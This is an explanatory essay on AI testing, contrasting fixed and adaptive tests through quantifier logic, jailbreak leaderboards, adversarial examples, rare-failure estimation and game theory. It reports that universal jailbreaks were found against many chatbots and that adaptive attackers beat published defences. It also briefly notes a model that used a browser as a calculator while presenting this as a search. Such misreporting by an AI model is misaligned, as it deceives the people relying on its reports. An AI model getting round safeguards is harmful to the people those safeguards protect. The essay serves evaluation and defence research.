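# Does a test that adapts to the model being tested show a real weakness?

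## Background: tests, claims and the order of quantifiers

Developers, governments and outside researchers test AI systems to learn what the systems can do and how they go wrong. A tester gives a system questions or tasks, compares the responses with some standard, and draws a conclusion. Often the questions exist before the tester has seen the system, but a tester can also study one system and search for something it gets wrong. Searching this way finds faults that prewritten questions miss, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. If a tester can find a fault in any system by studying it for long enough, it is unclear what finding one shows.

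People who test the safeguards on chatbots run into this problem all the time. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with a request its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, states in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. That finding alone does not distinguish between the systems. But the Institute also compared two leading models released six months apart, and finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on one as on the other.

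The nonprofit FAR.AI used a different method and got a different result. In the summer of 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried the same 1,500 prepared attacks on the flagship models of four developers. Hundreds of the attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and hundreds were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's plain-language summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), nevertheless includes the sentence "Every frontier AI model has a price to break." That is a conjecture for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers could estimate only that an attacker using their method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists. The average cost for Grok 4.5 was about $58.

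### Models, items and answer keys

Here, a model is a trained program that takes an input and returns a response, such as a chatbot or a program that labels photographs. Companies usually add filters to a chatbot, and an outside tester sees only the combined system, so "model" also refers to that system.

A test item is one question or problem. The answer key is the standard that settles which responses to it are correct or acceptable. For the item "What is 17 times 6?" the key is the number 102. Many items have no single right answer, and graders then work from a rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), describes a rubric as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. (The Network joins government institutes from nine countries and the European Union.)

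Graders, some of which are AI models, make mistakes. Timm and colleagues used three automated graders and counted a response as a success for the attacker only when it met all three graders' thresholds. They checked the verdicts against human labels on 600 responses. The graders missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses.

A model fails an item when its response falls short of the key. Chatbots can respond differently each time, and a tester may care about a whole family of requests, so in practice testers also need a rule for turning many responses into one verdict. FAR.AI's testers counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemistry or hacking.

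### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, the tester chooses the items without knowing anything about the particular model that will take it. A written driving-theory exam is a fixed test. In an adaptive test, the items depend on the outputs, weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or code of the particular model being tested. An oral examiner who hears a candidate hesitate over right of way and then asks three more questions about it is giving an adaptive test.

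A test adapts to a model if information about that model affects the choice of items. Timm and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between static and dynamic attacks. An attack can be static even if another AI model rewrites it, so long as the rewriter never sees the target's response. It can also run over several messages, so long as the tester wrote the later ones in advance. A dynamic attack involves a search that queries the target repeatedly and changes the attack based on the responses. The leaderboard used only static attacks because searching against each live model costs far more, and its makers acknowledge that static attacks tend to stall against the best-defended targets.

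An attack from a fixed list can still be selected adaptively. Suppose a tester runs all 1,500 prepared attacks on Grok 4.5 and publishes the one that worked best. The choice of which attack to publish depends on Grok's responses. So the share of attacks that succeeded and the most successful attack are different kinds of result, even though they come from the same run.

A test still counts as fixed if the developer has adapted the model to it, whether on purpose or by accident. Developers patch attacks that circulate widely, which is why FAR.AI's testers reworked public ones before using them. A benchmark's contents can also end up in the training data, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that systems may then score higher on that benchmark than they would on unseen questions.

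### Attacks and attackers

Testers searching for a failure often find an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered or searched for so that a particular model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, mentions altered images that led a vision program to take stop signs for speed-limit signs. Red teaming is a broader activity, an organised effort to find flaws in a system, often by attacking it.

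How much a successful attack matters depends on the attacker. A bicycle lock that holds for ten minutes against a hacksaw may fail almost at once against an angle grinder, so anyone who calls the lock good should say what kind of thief they mean. For an AI system, the description of the attacker is called the threat model. It covers what the attacker wants, knows and may change, as well as their budget, which is the queries, computation or expert hours they can use. The 40-fold gap that the AI Security Institute measured is a difference in budget.

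Attackers also differ widely in what they know about the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can read the model's weights, attackers who see the scores the model gives to each possible next word, and attackers who see only the finished text. The attackers in the study adapted to each defence and had large budgets. They got past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defences reported attack success near zero.

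### The order of quantifiers

Statements about tests often contain both "every" and "there is". Logicians call these expressions quantifiers, and their order changes the meaning. Every lock on a street has a key that opens it, but nobody concludes from this that one key opens them all. The mistake is easier to make with AI systems, because "for every model there is a test that it fails" and "there is a test that every model fails" can both be shortened to "all models are vulnerable".

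Let M be the set of models in question and T the set of items a tester may use, and let F(m, t) mean that model m fails item t. The two orders are:

(1) For every model m there is an item t that m fails: ∀m ∈ M ∃t ∈ T F(m, t).

(2) There is an item t that every model m fails: ∃t ∈ T ∀m ∈ M F(m, t).

In (1), the item may change from model to model, so we can write it as t = g(m), where g is the tester's method for finding an item that model m fails. Adaptive testing is an attempt to carry out such a method. In (2), all the models must fail the same item.

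Statement (2) implies statement (1). Suppose there is an item t* that every model fails. Then each model fails at least one item, namely t*. Statement (1) does not imply statement (2), because the items that models fail may differ from one model to another. A small table is enough to prove this.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score on the whole set | Score on the item a tester picks for this model |
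|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | fails | passes | passes | passes | 75% | 0% |
| Model B | passes | fails | passes | passes | 75% | 0% |
| Model C | passes | passes | fails | passes | 75% | 0% |
| Model D | passes | passes | passes | fails | 75% | 0% |

Each model fails only its own item. Statement (1) is therefore true, and a tester who knows the models can choose items that reduce each model's score to 0%. Statement (2) is false because, for any given item, three of the four models pass. A tester who must choose an item before learning which model will be tested, and who chooses at random, finds a failure one time in four. This is also the value of the table as a game between tester and developer.

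Both percentages are correct. The 75% measures how often a model passes on this set of items, and the 0% means that a tester who looked for a failure found one. But the 0% does little to distinguish between models. A model E that failed all four items would score 0% on the whole set and 0% on whatever item a tester picked for it. Its score in the last column would be the same as A's, although it fails four times as often. Similarly, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for both of the models it tested, and the difference between them appeared only when the Institute also reported the effort involved.

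Both statements also depend on what M and T contain. Without item 1 in the table, model A fails nothing, so (1) becomes false as well. The same is true of FAR.AI's results if a model counts as failing an attack when the attack is a universal jailbreak for it. Two of the four models failed none of the 1,500 attacks, so neither statement holds within that pool. The AI Security Institute's finding has form (1), where T contains any attack its experts could devise. For each system, they found a technique that was "universal" in the sense that it worked across many harmful requests. The finding does not show whether any one technique worked on every system.

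### What people want to conclude

*Validity*, a chapter by the Stanford AIMS Lab in a textbook on AI measurement, treats validity as a property of the interpretation people give to scores, so the same test can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sorts conclusions by how far they reach beyond the data. Its example uses the attack success rate, which is the share of an attacker's goals that a judge counts as met, under a stated rule for counting attempts. Suppose one jailbreaking method scores 65% on a system and another scores 40%. The statement that 65 is more than 40 is descriptive and indisputable. The claim that the gap will hold beyond the attacks in the study is inferential and needs statistics. The claim that the first method is superior is evaluative, and it also depends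 on whether the success rate was the right thing to measure. The paper compares this with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Even if the difference is statistically solid, judging the new treatment better also requires considering its side effects.

Most reports of AI tests aim at one of five claims:

- This model has a fault. With m held fixed, the claim is ∃t F(m, t). One item is enough, and how the tester came by it makes no difference to the truth of the claim, provided the answer key is right.
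- This model is robust. It behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set S, or in symbols ∀t ∈ S ¬F(m, t), where ¬ means "not". A single failure inside S refutes the claim. Passing a test that samples only part of S does not prove it, and Timm and colleagues accordingly warn that a model can meet their standard and still be insecure.
- This model is less safe than that one. Every model in the table has a fault, so the existence of a fault cannot settle the matter. The claim needs a quantity, such as a failure rate or the budget it takes to find a failure, and testers have to measure that quantity in a comparable way for both models.
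- This model cannot do a certain task under stated conditions. A failed attempt shows that the model did not do the task that time. "Cannot" also covers the other prompts and further attempts that the conditions allow, so there is a "for every" hidden inside it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes the practical point that a prompt which suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one.
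- All models of this kind share a limit. The sentence is ambiguous. It may mean (1), that each model has some failing of its own, or (2), that one item defeats them all. If "this kind" takes in models that nobody has built yet, tests on the existing ones cannot establish either reading, and the claim needs an argument about how such models work.

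## What counts as a weakness

One failed item is enough to show that a model has a fault. People who call a system weak usually mean something stronger. An engineer may mean that the system fails often, a security specialist may mean that an attacker could get in, and a scientist may mean that the system has learned the wrong thing. The same test result can be good evidence for one of these claims and irrelevant to the others.

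### Four meanings

Chatbots vary their responses, so the definitions start from a probability. Let p(m, t) be the probability that model m's response to item t falls short of the answer key. For a program that always responds in the same way, p(m, t) is either 0 or 1. "Weakness" can then mean any of the following:

- Existence: some item makes the model err. In symbols, ∃t ∈ T p(m, t) ≥ c, where c is a threshold that the tester states beforehand.
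- Frequency: the model errs often on the inputs it will meet. If D is the distribution of those inputs, the error rate r is the average of p(m, t) over D. The model is weak in this sense if r is higher than the people responsible will accept.
- Findability: an attacker described by a threat model has a method that, within a stated budget, will probably produce an item t with p(m, t) ≥ c, and the attacker can put that item to use.
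- Common cause: some feature of the model makes it fail t and also makes it fail other items that nobody derived from t. Changing that feature would change the model's responses to all of them.

A language model picks each next word at random according to a list of probabilities, and the usual formula for these probabilities never gives exactly zero. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely words, every finite text therefore has some chance of appearing in response to every prompt. If the threshold c could be any number above zero, existence would hold for every such model and every bad output.

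If the error rate r is positive, at least one item makes the model fail. An attacker needs at most 1/r attempts on average to find such an item, because trying ordinary inputs one after another takes that many. Failures can still be easy to find when the error rate is low, since an attacker can try inputs that ordinary users never would. If a trick that works becomes widely known, more people will use it, which changes the input distribution D and raises the error rate.

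### The argument from the perfect classifier

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of machine-learning security, argues for taking every adversarial example seriously. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as malicious and harmless software. If it gave the right class for every possible input, nobody could manipulate it into giving a wrong one. So any adversarial example proves that the classifier is imperfect, and it is a mistake to treat accuracy and robustness as rival goals.

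The argument is valid, but one adversarial example proves only one error, and Papernot and colleagues themselves explain why it may prove little more. Accuracy on a test set estimates how often a classifier is right on inputs drawn from D, so a classifier can score 100% and still be wrong on any number of inputs that have zero probability under D. For example, a program that reads postcodes might correctly read every envelope the post office will ever handle but misread millions of ink patterns that nobody would write.

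How much harm the hidden errors do depends on how likely an attacker is to look for them. Papernot and colleagues suppose that an attacker is present with probability q, and that the attack adds α to the average loss of even the best classifier available to the defender. They prove that the defender's expected loss is at least L + qα, where L is the loss without an attacker. If L is 2% and α is 30 percentage points, the expected loss is at least 5% when an attacker is present one time in ten, and at least 17% when one is present half the time.

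Researchers often use a measure that mixes existence with frequency. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, write it as

P(∃z such that ‖z‖ ≤ ε and h(X + z) ≠ f(X + z)), with X drawn from D.

Here h is the classifier, f gives the true class, and z is a change no larger than ε. The formula gives the share of ordinary inputs that have a failure within distance ε. In 2018, the best defence on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, classified fewer than half of the pictures correctly when such changes were allowed, even though they were tiny. The best ordinary classifiers got more than 95% of the unaltered pictures right. Later defences did better, but accuracy under these changes and accuracy on unaltered pictures still measure different things.

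Both the formula and the argument require an answer key that covers every input, including altered ones, and a model must be able, in principle, to match that key. If the key depends on the model's own output, as in a diagonal construction, the perfect classifier that the argument starts from may not exist.

### Passwords and hash functions

Suppose a system opens for one password of twelve letters and digits, and the answer key says it should stay shut for strangers. The system then has exactly one failing input, the password typed by a stranger. A lock with a four-digit PIN also has exactly one, so a test that checks only whether a failing input exists cannot distinguish the two. But there are about 3 × 10²¹ possible passwords, so a stranger guessing a million a second would need about 50 million years on average to find the right one, while finding the PIN would take about 5,000 guesses.

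A tester who has read the password file can get into the system on the first attempt. That shows only what someone with the file could do. The same is true of attacks that depend on reading a model's weights when the developer keeps the weights secret.

Now suppose a programming error makes the system compare only the first four characters. More than 200 trillion wrong strings will also open it, and the guesser will find one within 15 seconds. A tester who finds a wrong string that works has evidence of a common cause, a single error that lets many wrong strings in, whereas finding the right password would provide no such evidence.

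Cryptography has a clearer case, in which a failure certainly exists but perhaps nobody can find it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed-length string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-1, a US standard, produces 160-bit fingerprints. Two texts with the same fingerprint are called a collision, and collisions can let a forger move a digital signature from one document to another. Every hash function must have collisions, because there are 2ⁿ possible fingerprints of n bits but 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 texts of n bits or fewer, so some of those texts must share a fingerprint.

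Rogaway (2007) pointed out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that no hash function meets the definition cryptographers would like to use, which is that no efficient program outputs a collision. For any two texts that collide, there is a short, fast program that simply prints them, even if nobody is in a position to write it. People call a hash function "collision resistant" when nobody knows such a program, but it is hard to define mathematically what humanity knows.

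Rogaway changes the form of the theorems. A traditional theorem states that if there is an effective attack on some signature scheme, then there is an effective program for finding collisions. This is empty, because such a program always exists. The improved theorem gives an explicit recipe for turning any attack on the scheme into a collision. So as long as nobody can produce a collision, nobody can break the scheme.

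In 2017 researchers in Amsterdam and at Google published a collision for SHA-1. The function had not changed and the collision had always existed, but people had become able to find it.

The definition of findability has the same problem if "has a method" only means that a method exists. For any model with a universal jailbreak, there is a short program that prints the jailbreak. A useful claim has to be about methods that somebody can actually describe and run. Timm and colleagues' $14,000 estimate is such a claim, and a better method could suddenly lower the cost.

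Bubeck and colleagues showed that computational difficulty, which protects the defender in cryptography, can work against the defender in machine learning. They list four possible reasons why all known classifiers have adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not found the right algorithm. They then constructed a task for which the third reason holds. An ordinary classifier for this task is easy to learn, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust one. But any algorithm that learns from statistical averages over the data, as most known ones do, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the inputs to find the robust one. The theorem concerns the work of building a robust classifier and sets no minimum on the work of attacking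 a fragile one.

### Dictated text

Sometimes the failing input takes no effort to find. If a user types an offensive sentence and asks a chatbot to repeat it, nearly any chatbot can be made to comply. This is a fixed test, because nobody has to study the particular model first, and it comes close to being one item that every model fails, which is the stronger order of quantifiers from the last section. Yet the result tells us almost nothing, so the stronger order does not by itself make a failure important.

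Whether a chatbot fails when it repeats a user's harmful words depends on the answer key. It fails if the key forbids the sentence itself, but passes if the key forbids only giving users harmful information or abilities that they lacked. The result can also depend on the threat model. A chatbot that posts under a company's name to thousands of readers does some harm by repeating an insult, because it gives the attacker the audience they wanted. When the attacker wants knowledge, as with dangerous instructions, a sensible grader ignores whatever the prompt already contained.

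### Tests tailored to people

A successful search for errors is not enough to show that a system is defective, because by that standard people would be defective too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that ten image-recognition programs would mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake, or broccoli for cabbage, or the reverse. They added a blurring stage modelled on the eye to bring the programs closer to human sight. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked which of the two things they had seen.

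Most participants did worse on the altered pictures than on the originals: 29 of 35 with pets, 19 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 with vegetables. The alterations were visible, so they might only have made the pictures harder to see. To check this, the researchers also flipped the pattern of alterations upside down before adding it to the picture. Most participants did better with the flipped pattern than with the upright one. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the targeted answer more often than chance.

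With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object, so the experiment shows a weakness under a narrow threat model, in which the attacker controls how long the victim looks. The researchers had adapted the pictures to computer programs and to human eyesight in general, but not to the individual participants. Each participant therefore faced a fixed test, and its success is a case of transfer.

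*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) came closer to an adaptive test of each person. In its first experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes received a reward. Before each choice, a computer adversary decided which squares would give a reward, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. It had been trained to steer players toward one square, using a neural network that imitated the choices of 484 earlier players, and during the game it took account of the current player's earlier choices. The 157 new players chose that square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The adversary placed rewards on the other square mostly when the player was unlikely to choose it.

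The tailoring made a large difference. The researchers also trained an adversary against a simple learning algorithm, and it steered that algorithm to the preferred square 73.4% of the time. The adversary for humans steered the algorithm there only 55.2% of the time, and the adversary for the algorithm steered the network that imitated humans there 58.1% of the time.

In the second experiment, people had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. The adversary chose only the order of the signals, without seeing anyone's responses. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In the third experiment, people could send money to a partner. The experimenters tripled it, and the partner decided how much to return. Playing the partner, an adversary built to maximise its own earnings returned a lot at first and much less later, and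 it earned significantly more than one built to make the outcome fair.

These experiments show that such weaknesses exist and that an attacker who has data on several hundred people and controls the situation can find them. They don't measure how often anything similar happens in daily life. Measuring that would require sampling the situations people are actually in.

### From rates to daily failures

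How often a model fails matters more as use grows. If a chatbot fails once in a million queries and handles 100 million queries a day, it fails 100 times a day on average. N queries at failure rate r produce Nr failures on average, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ if the queries are independent. The table applies the first formula to a day's use and the second to a safety test of one million queries.

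| True error rate | Expected failures a day at 100 million queries | Chance that a million-query test contains a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 10% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 0.1% |

A test that finds no failures is thus weaker evidence than it sounds. Even after a million independent queries without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 300 failures a day at 100 million queries a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious the failures are, since 300 deleted databases would matter far more than 300 clumsy jokes.

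A test that takes one response per question can miss many harmful requests that a model sometimes complies with. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When each model gave only its most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 responses per request, Llama complied at least once with 74.0% of them and Qwen with 63.9%. Olmo-3-7B's rate rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

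With so many responses, even a very good grader could produce such numbers by mistake. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would, on average, flag one for every request. But if false alarms were spread evenly over requests and models, their rate could not have been higher than about one in 50,000, or Olmo's figure would have been higher. At that rate, they would account for at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

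### Forecasting rare failures

Sampling 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, and for failures of one in a billion it is hopeless. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, an old statistical method. They altered the model's internal activity so that it complied more often, sampled from the altered model, and gave each harmful response a weight to undo the alteration. The estimate from k responses x₁, …, xₖ is

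(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to that response. Suppose the altered model writes a certain harmful response one time in ten and the original one time in 100,000. Each appearance then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, and the average comes out at 1 in 100,000, as it should. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

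The tester deliberately searches for failures in one particular model but still gets a sound estimate of how often they occur, because the tester knows how much the search inflated each failure's probability. An ordinary jailbreak search does not record this. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs.

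Yang and colleagues altered the model's weights instead and estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the experiments that were easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. Its estimates for GPT-2 Small were still rough, with a 95th-percentile error that averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the unaltered model and keep shifting sampling effort towards unfinished responses that look likely to end in the failure.

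All three methods estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt, and that rate varies enormously between prompts. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The smaller estimate is too low to check by repeated sampling, but many of the other rewordings also changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

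Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed the variation between prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured each prompt's probability p of producing the bad behaviour and converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the score that only one prompt in n exceeds rises roughly linearly with log n, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts. In one set of forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 prompts to predict the worst among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, which is not true when attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also warn against relying on optimised search alone, since it can find failures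 too rare to occur in practice and miss others that do occur.

Developers can also take the distribution from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had the new model write another. When the real rate of some misbehaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was correct 92% of the time. Prompts that OpenAI had picked because earlier models misbehaved on them predicted the direction for disallowed content correctly only 54% of the time, which is close to chance, though such prompts may still be good for finding failures.

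Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its largest error was in how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) limits the method to behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing for anything rarer. At 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 500 times a day.

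### Faults and artefacts

None of these rates explains why a model fails, which is what people disagree about most with adversarial examples. Some regard an error on a specially altered image as a fault in the model, while others regard it as an artefact of the way the tester made the image.

One reason to call the failure an artefact is that the correct answer may be unclear. Elsayed and colleagues observe that an altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, and that it is hard to say what its true class is. They assumed that a small change doesn't alter the class, and used the label people had given the original. Human judgement can't simply be the standard, because then people could never be wrong about a picture, and the experiment with the 38 participants would have made no sense. The argument for an artefact is weaker when the test asks whether a number is prime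 or a piece of software works, because the correct answer is much clearer.

However, a strange input can expose an ordinary defect. Typing nonsense reveals that the lock compares only four characters, which is a defect even though customers don't type nonsense. Image classifiers that rely on patterns people overlook and Go programs that misjudge a whole type of position have the same kind of fault.

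To test whether failures have a common cause, a tester can propose one, use it to predict which new items the model will fail and which similar ones it will pass, and check the predictions. Elsayed and colleagues' experiment did this in part by turning the pattern of alterations upside down. On two programs that weren't used to make the pictures, the original alterations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed the answer for fewer than 1.5% of images. This rules out the explanation that any disturbance of that size would work, but leaves open which features of the pattern mattered. A stronger check is to change the suspected cause inside the model. If the errors on the new items also disappear, the original failure was part of a wider weakness. If only the original item improves, the developer may just have taught the model the answer to it.

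## When choosing the test after the model changes the result

The side that moves second in a contest, after seeing the other's choice, has the advantage. A tester who studies a model before choosing a test item has this advantage, as does a developer who sees the test before finishing the model. Game theory gives exact results on how large the advantage can be and when it disappears.

### The max–min inequality

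We can treat testing as a game in which the developer submits a model m and the tester picks an item t. The tester's score, F(m, t), is now 1 if the model fails the item and 0 if it passes. The tester tries to maximize this score, while the developer tries to minimize it.

If the tester chooses first, the developer replies with whichever model does best on that item, so the most the tester can secure is max_t min_m F(m, t). If the tester chooses second, the best the developer can do is hold the tester to min_m max_t F(m, t). The max–min inequality relates the two:

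max_t min_m F(m, t) ≤ min_m max_t F(m, t).

The proof takes two lines. For any item t′ and any model m′,

min_m F(m, t′) ≤ F(m′, t′) ≤ max_t F(m′, t).

The left side does not depend on m′ and the right side does not depend on t′, so the inequality still holds when we choose t′ to maximize the left side and m′ to minimize the right side.

In the earlier table of four models and four items, each model fails only one item, and no two models fail the same one. If the tester commits to item 1 first, the developer chooses model B, C or D, and the tester earns 0. If the developer commits to model A first, the tester chooses item 1 and earns 1. This is the largest possible gap between the two orders. When the only payoffs are 0 and 1, the inequality restates the earlier rule about quantifiers, because the left side equals 1 exactly when there is one item that every model fails, and the right side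 equals 1 exactly when every model fails at least one item.

### The minimax theorem and Yao's principle

The gap closes if both sides may choose at random and the second mover learns only the first mover's probabilities. A tester who picks one of the four items at random finds a failure one time in four, whichever model the developer submits. If the developer goes first and announces that it will submit each model with probability 1/4, the system fails with probability 1/4, whichever item the tester picks. Each side can guarantee a failure probability of 1/4 even when it goes first, so the order no longer matters.

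John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this type has such a value. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, describe the theorem as showing that a player loses nothing by going first and revealing a random strategy. In the notation used here,

min_p max_t Σ_m p(m) F(m, t) = max_q min_m Σ_t q(t) F(m, t),

where p(m) is the probability that the developer submits model m and q(t) is the probability that the tester picks item t. The theorem requires that each side has finitely many options, that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that both care about the average result. The first mover must also keep the outcome of the draw secret.

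The equality can fail when there are infinitely many options. Suppose model m solves problems up to size m, item t is a problem of size t, and neither m nor t has an upper limit. The developer can respond to any random mixture of problem sizes the tester announces with a model large enough to solve nearly all of them, and the tester can respond to any mixture of models the developer announces with a problem too large for nearly all of them. Whoever moves first therefore almost always loses. Later versions of the theorem cover many infinite games, but they require conditions that this game doesn't meet.

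In 1977 Andrew Yao applied the theorem to a game in which one player chooses a program and the other chooses its input. His result, now called Yao's principle, is that if there are finitely many programs and inputs, the best randomised program has the same expected running time on its worst input as the best deterministic program has on the hardest distribution of inputs.

Half of the principle is useful to testers and holds even when the sets are infinite. Suppose a tester finds a distribution of items on which every model in some class fails at least a share v of the time. Then any system that picks at random among those models also fails at least that often on average, so at least one item must make it fail with probability v or more. The tester has proved this for every such system without examining any of them, but the proof doesn't identify the item, which can differ from system to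 system.

### Repeated tries and visible draws

Suppose a developer deploys the random system, which independently picks one of the four models for each query. Any given item defeats it 25% of the time. The minimax theorem's guarantee of 1/4 applies only to a single try, and a tester who can try ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A tester who can see which model the system has picked before choosing the item succeeds every time.

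Computer scientists distinguish these situations by the type of adversary. Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic*, describe an oblivious adversary as one that fixes its whole strategy before the program makes any random draws. An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing how the program answered the earlier ones. The names can mislead, because an oblivious adversary still knows the program's code, but not the random draws, so its requests can form an adaptive test in the sense used so far.

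In Chen and colleagues' example, a computer has two pages of memory and a fast cache that holds one of them. Each round, an adversary requests a page. If the page is not in the cache, the computer fetches it and then chooses at random which of the two pages to keep there. An adversary that sees which page the computer kept can request the other one every round, so every request is a miss. An adversary that chose all its requests in advance gets n misses in n rounds with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a million for twenty rounds.

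Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, proved that random choices help very little against an adaptive adversary, because a program without them can do nearly as well. A recent example comes from the theory of language generation, where an algorithm sees sentences from an unknown language and must produce new ones. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) proves that random choices raise the density with which an algorithm can guarantee to cover the language to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but only if the adversary fixes the order of the sentences beforehand.

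Researchers have disagreed about whether random choices protect image classifiers. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, in its setting, a random mixture of classifiers can do better in the worst case than any single one. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argued in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) for avoiding randomness where possible. If a random classifier labels a picture correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At 99% accuracy, an attacker who submits the same picture 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

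Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the majority label. They compared it with a version that reuses the same noise every time. The random version was less robust at every setting they tried when an attacker kept resubmitting one picture. When the attacker instead searched for a damaging picture, the two versions did equally well once each used about five noisy copies.

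Their results for another defence, which adds noise and then removes it with an image generator, are less favourable to their case. Under attack, the random version classified 88% of pictures correctly, compared with only 67% for the version with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three matched the random version. So the defence did not need fresh randomness for every query, but fixing the noise completely lowered its accuracy by 21 percentage points.

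The four-model table shows why both sides can be right. A system can draw a new model for every query, or draw one model and keep it.

| Number of tries | Redraws every time | Draws once, tester repeats one item | Draws once, tester tries a new item each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 68% | 25% | 100% |
| 10 | 94% | 25% | 100% |

A system that reuses the same random choices on every try is better protected against an attacker who repeats one input, but this helps an attacker who searches through different inputs. A report of an attack should therefore state how many tries the attacker had and whether the system's random choices changed between them.

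Testers can also measure how much of a result comes from reacting to the draws. *Tight Bounds on the Cost of Adaptivity for the Meyerson Sketch* (2026), on a randomised algorithm for data streams, compares an adaptive run with a replay of the same inputs in which the adversary no longer reacts. The algorithm does worse on hard inputs in both runs, so the difference between the runs measures the effect of adaptivity. In the four-model game, a tester who sees the draws succeeds 100% of the time, while replaying the same items against fresh draws succeeds 25% of the time, so seeing the draws accounts for 75 percentage points.

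### Pooling many adaptive tests into one fixed test

Suppose a tester has studied every model in a finite set M and found an item g(m) that each one fails. The tester can put all these items into a single list S. Every model in M fails something on the list:

∃S ⊆ T, S finite, ∀m ∈ M ∃t ∈ S F(m, t).

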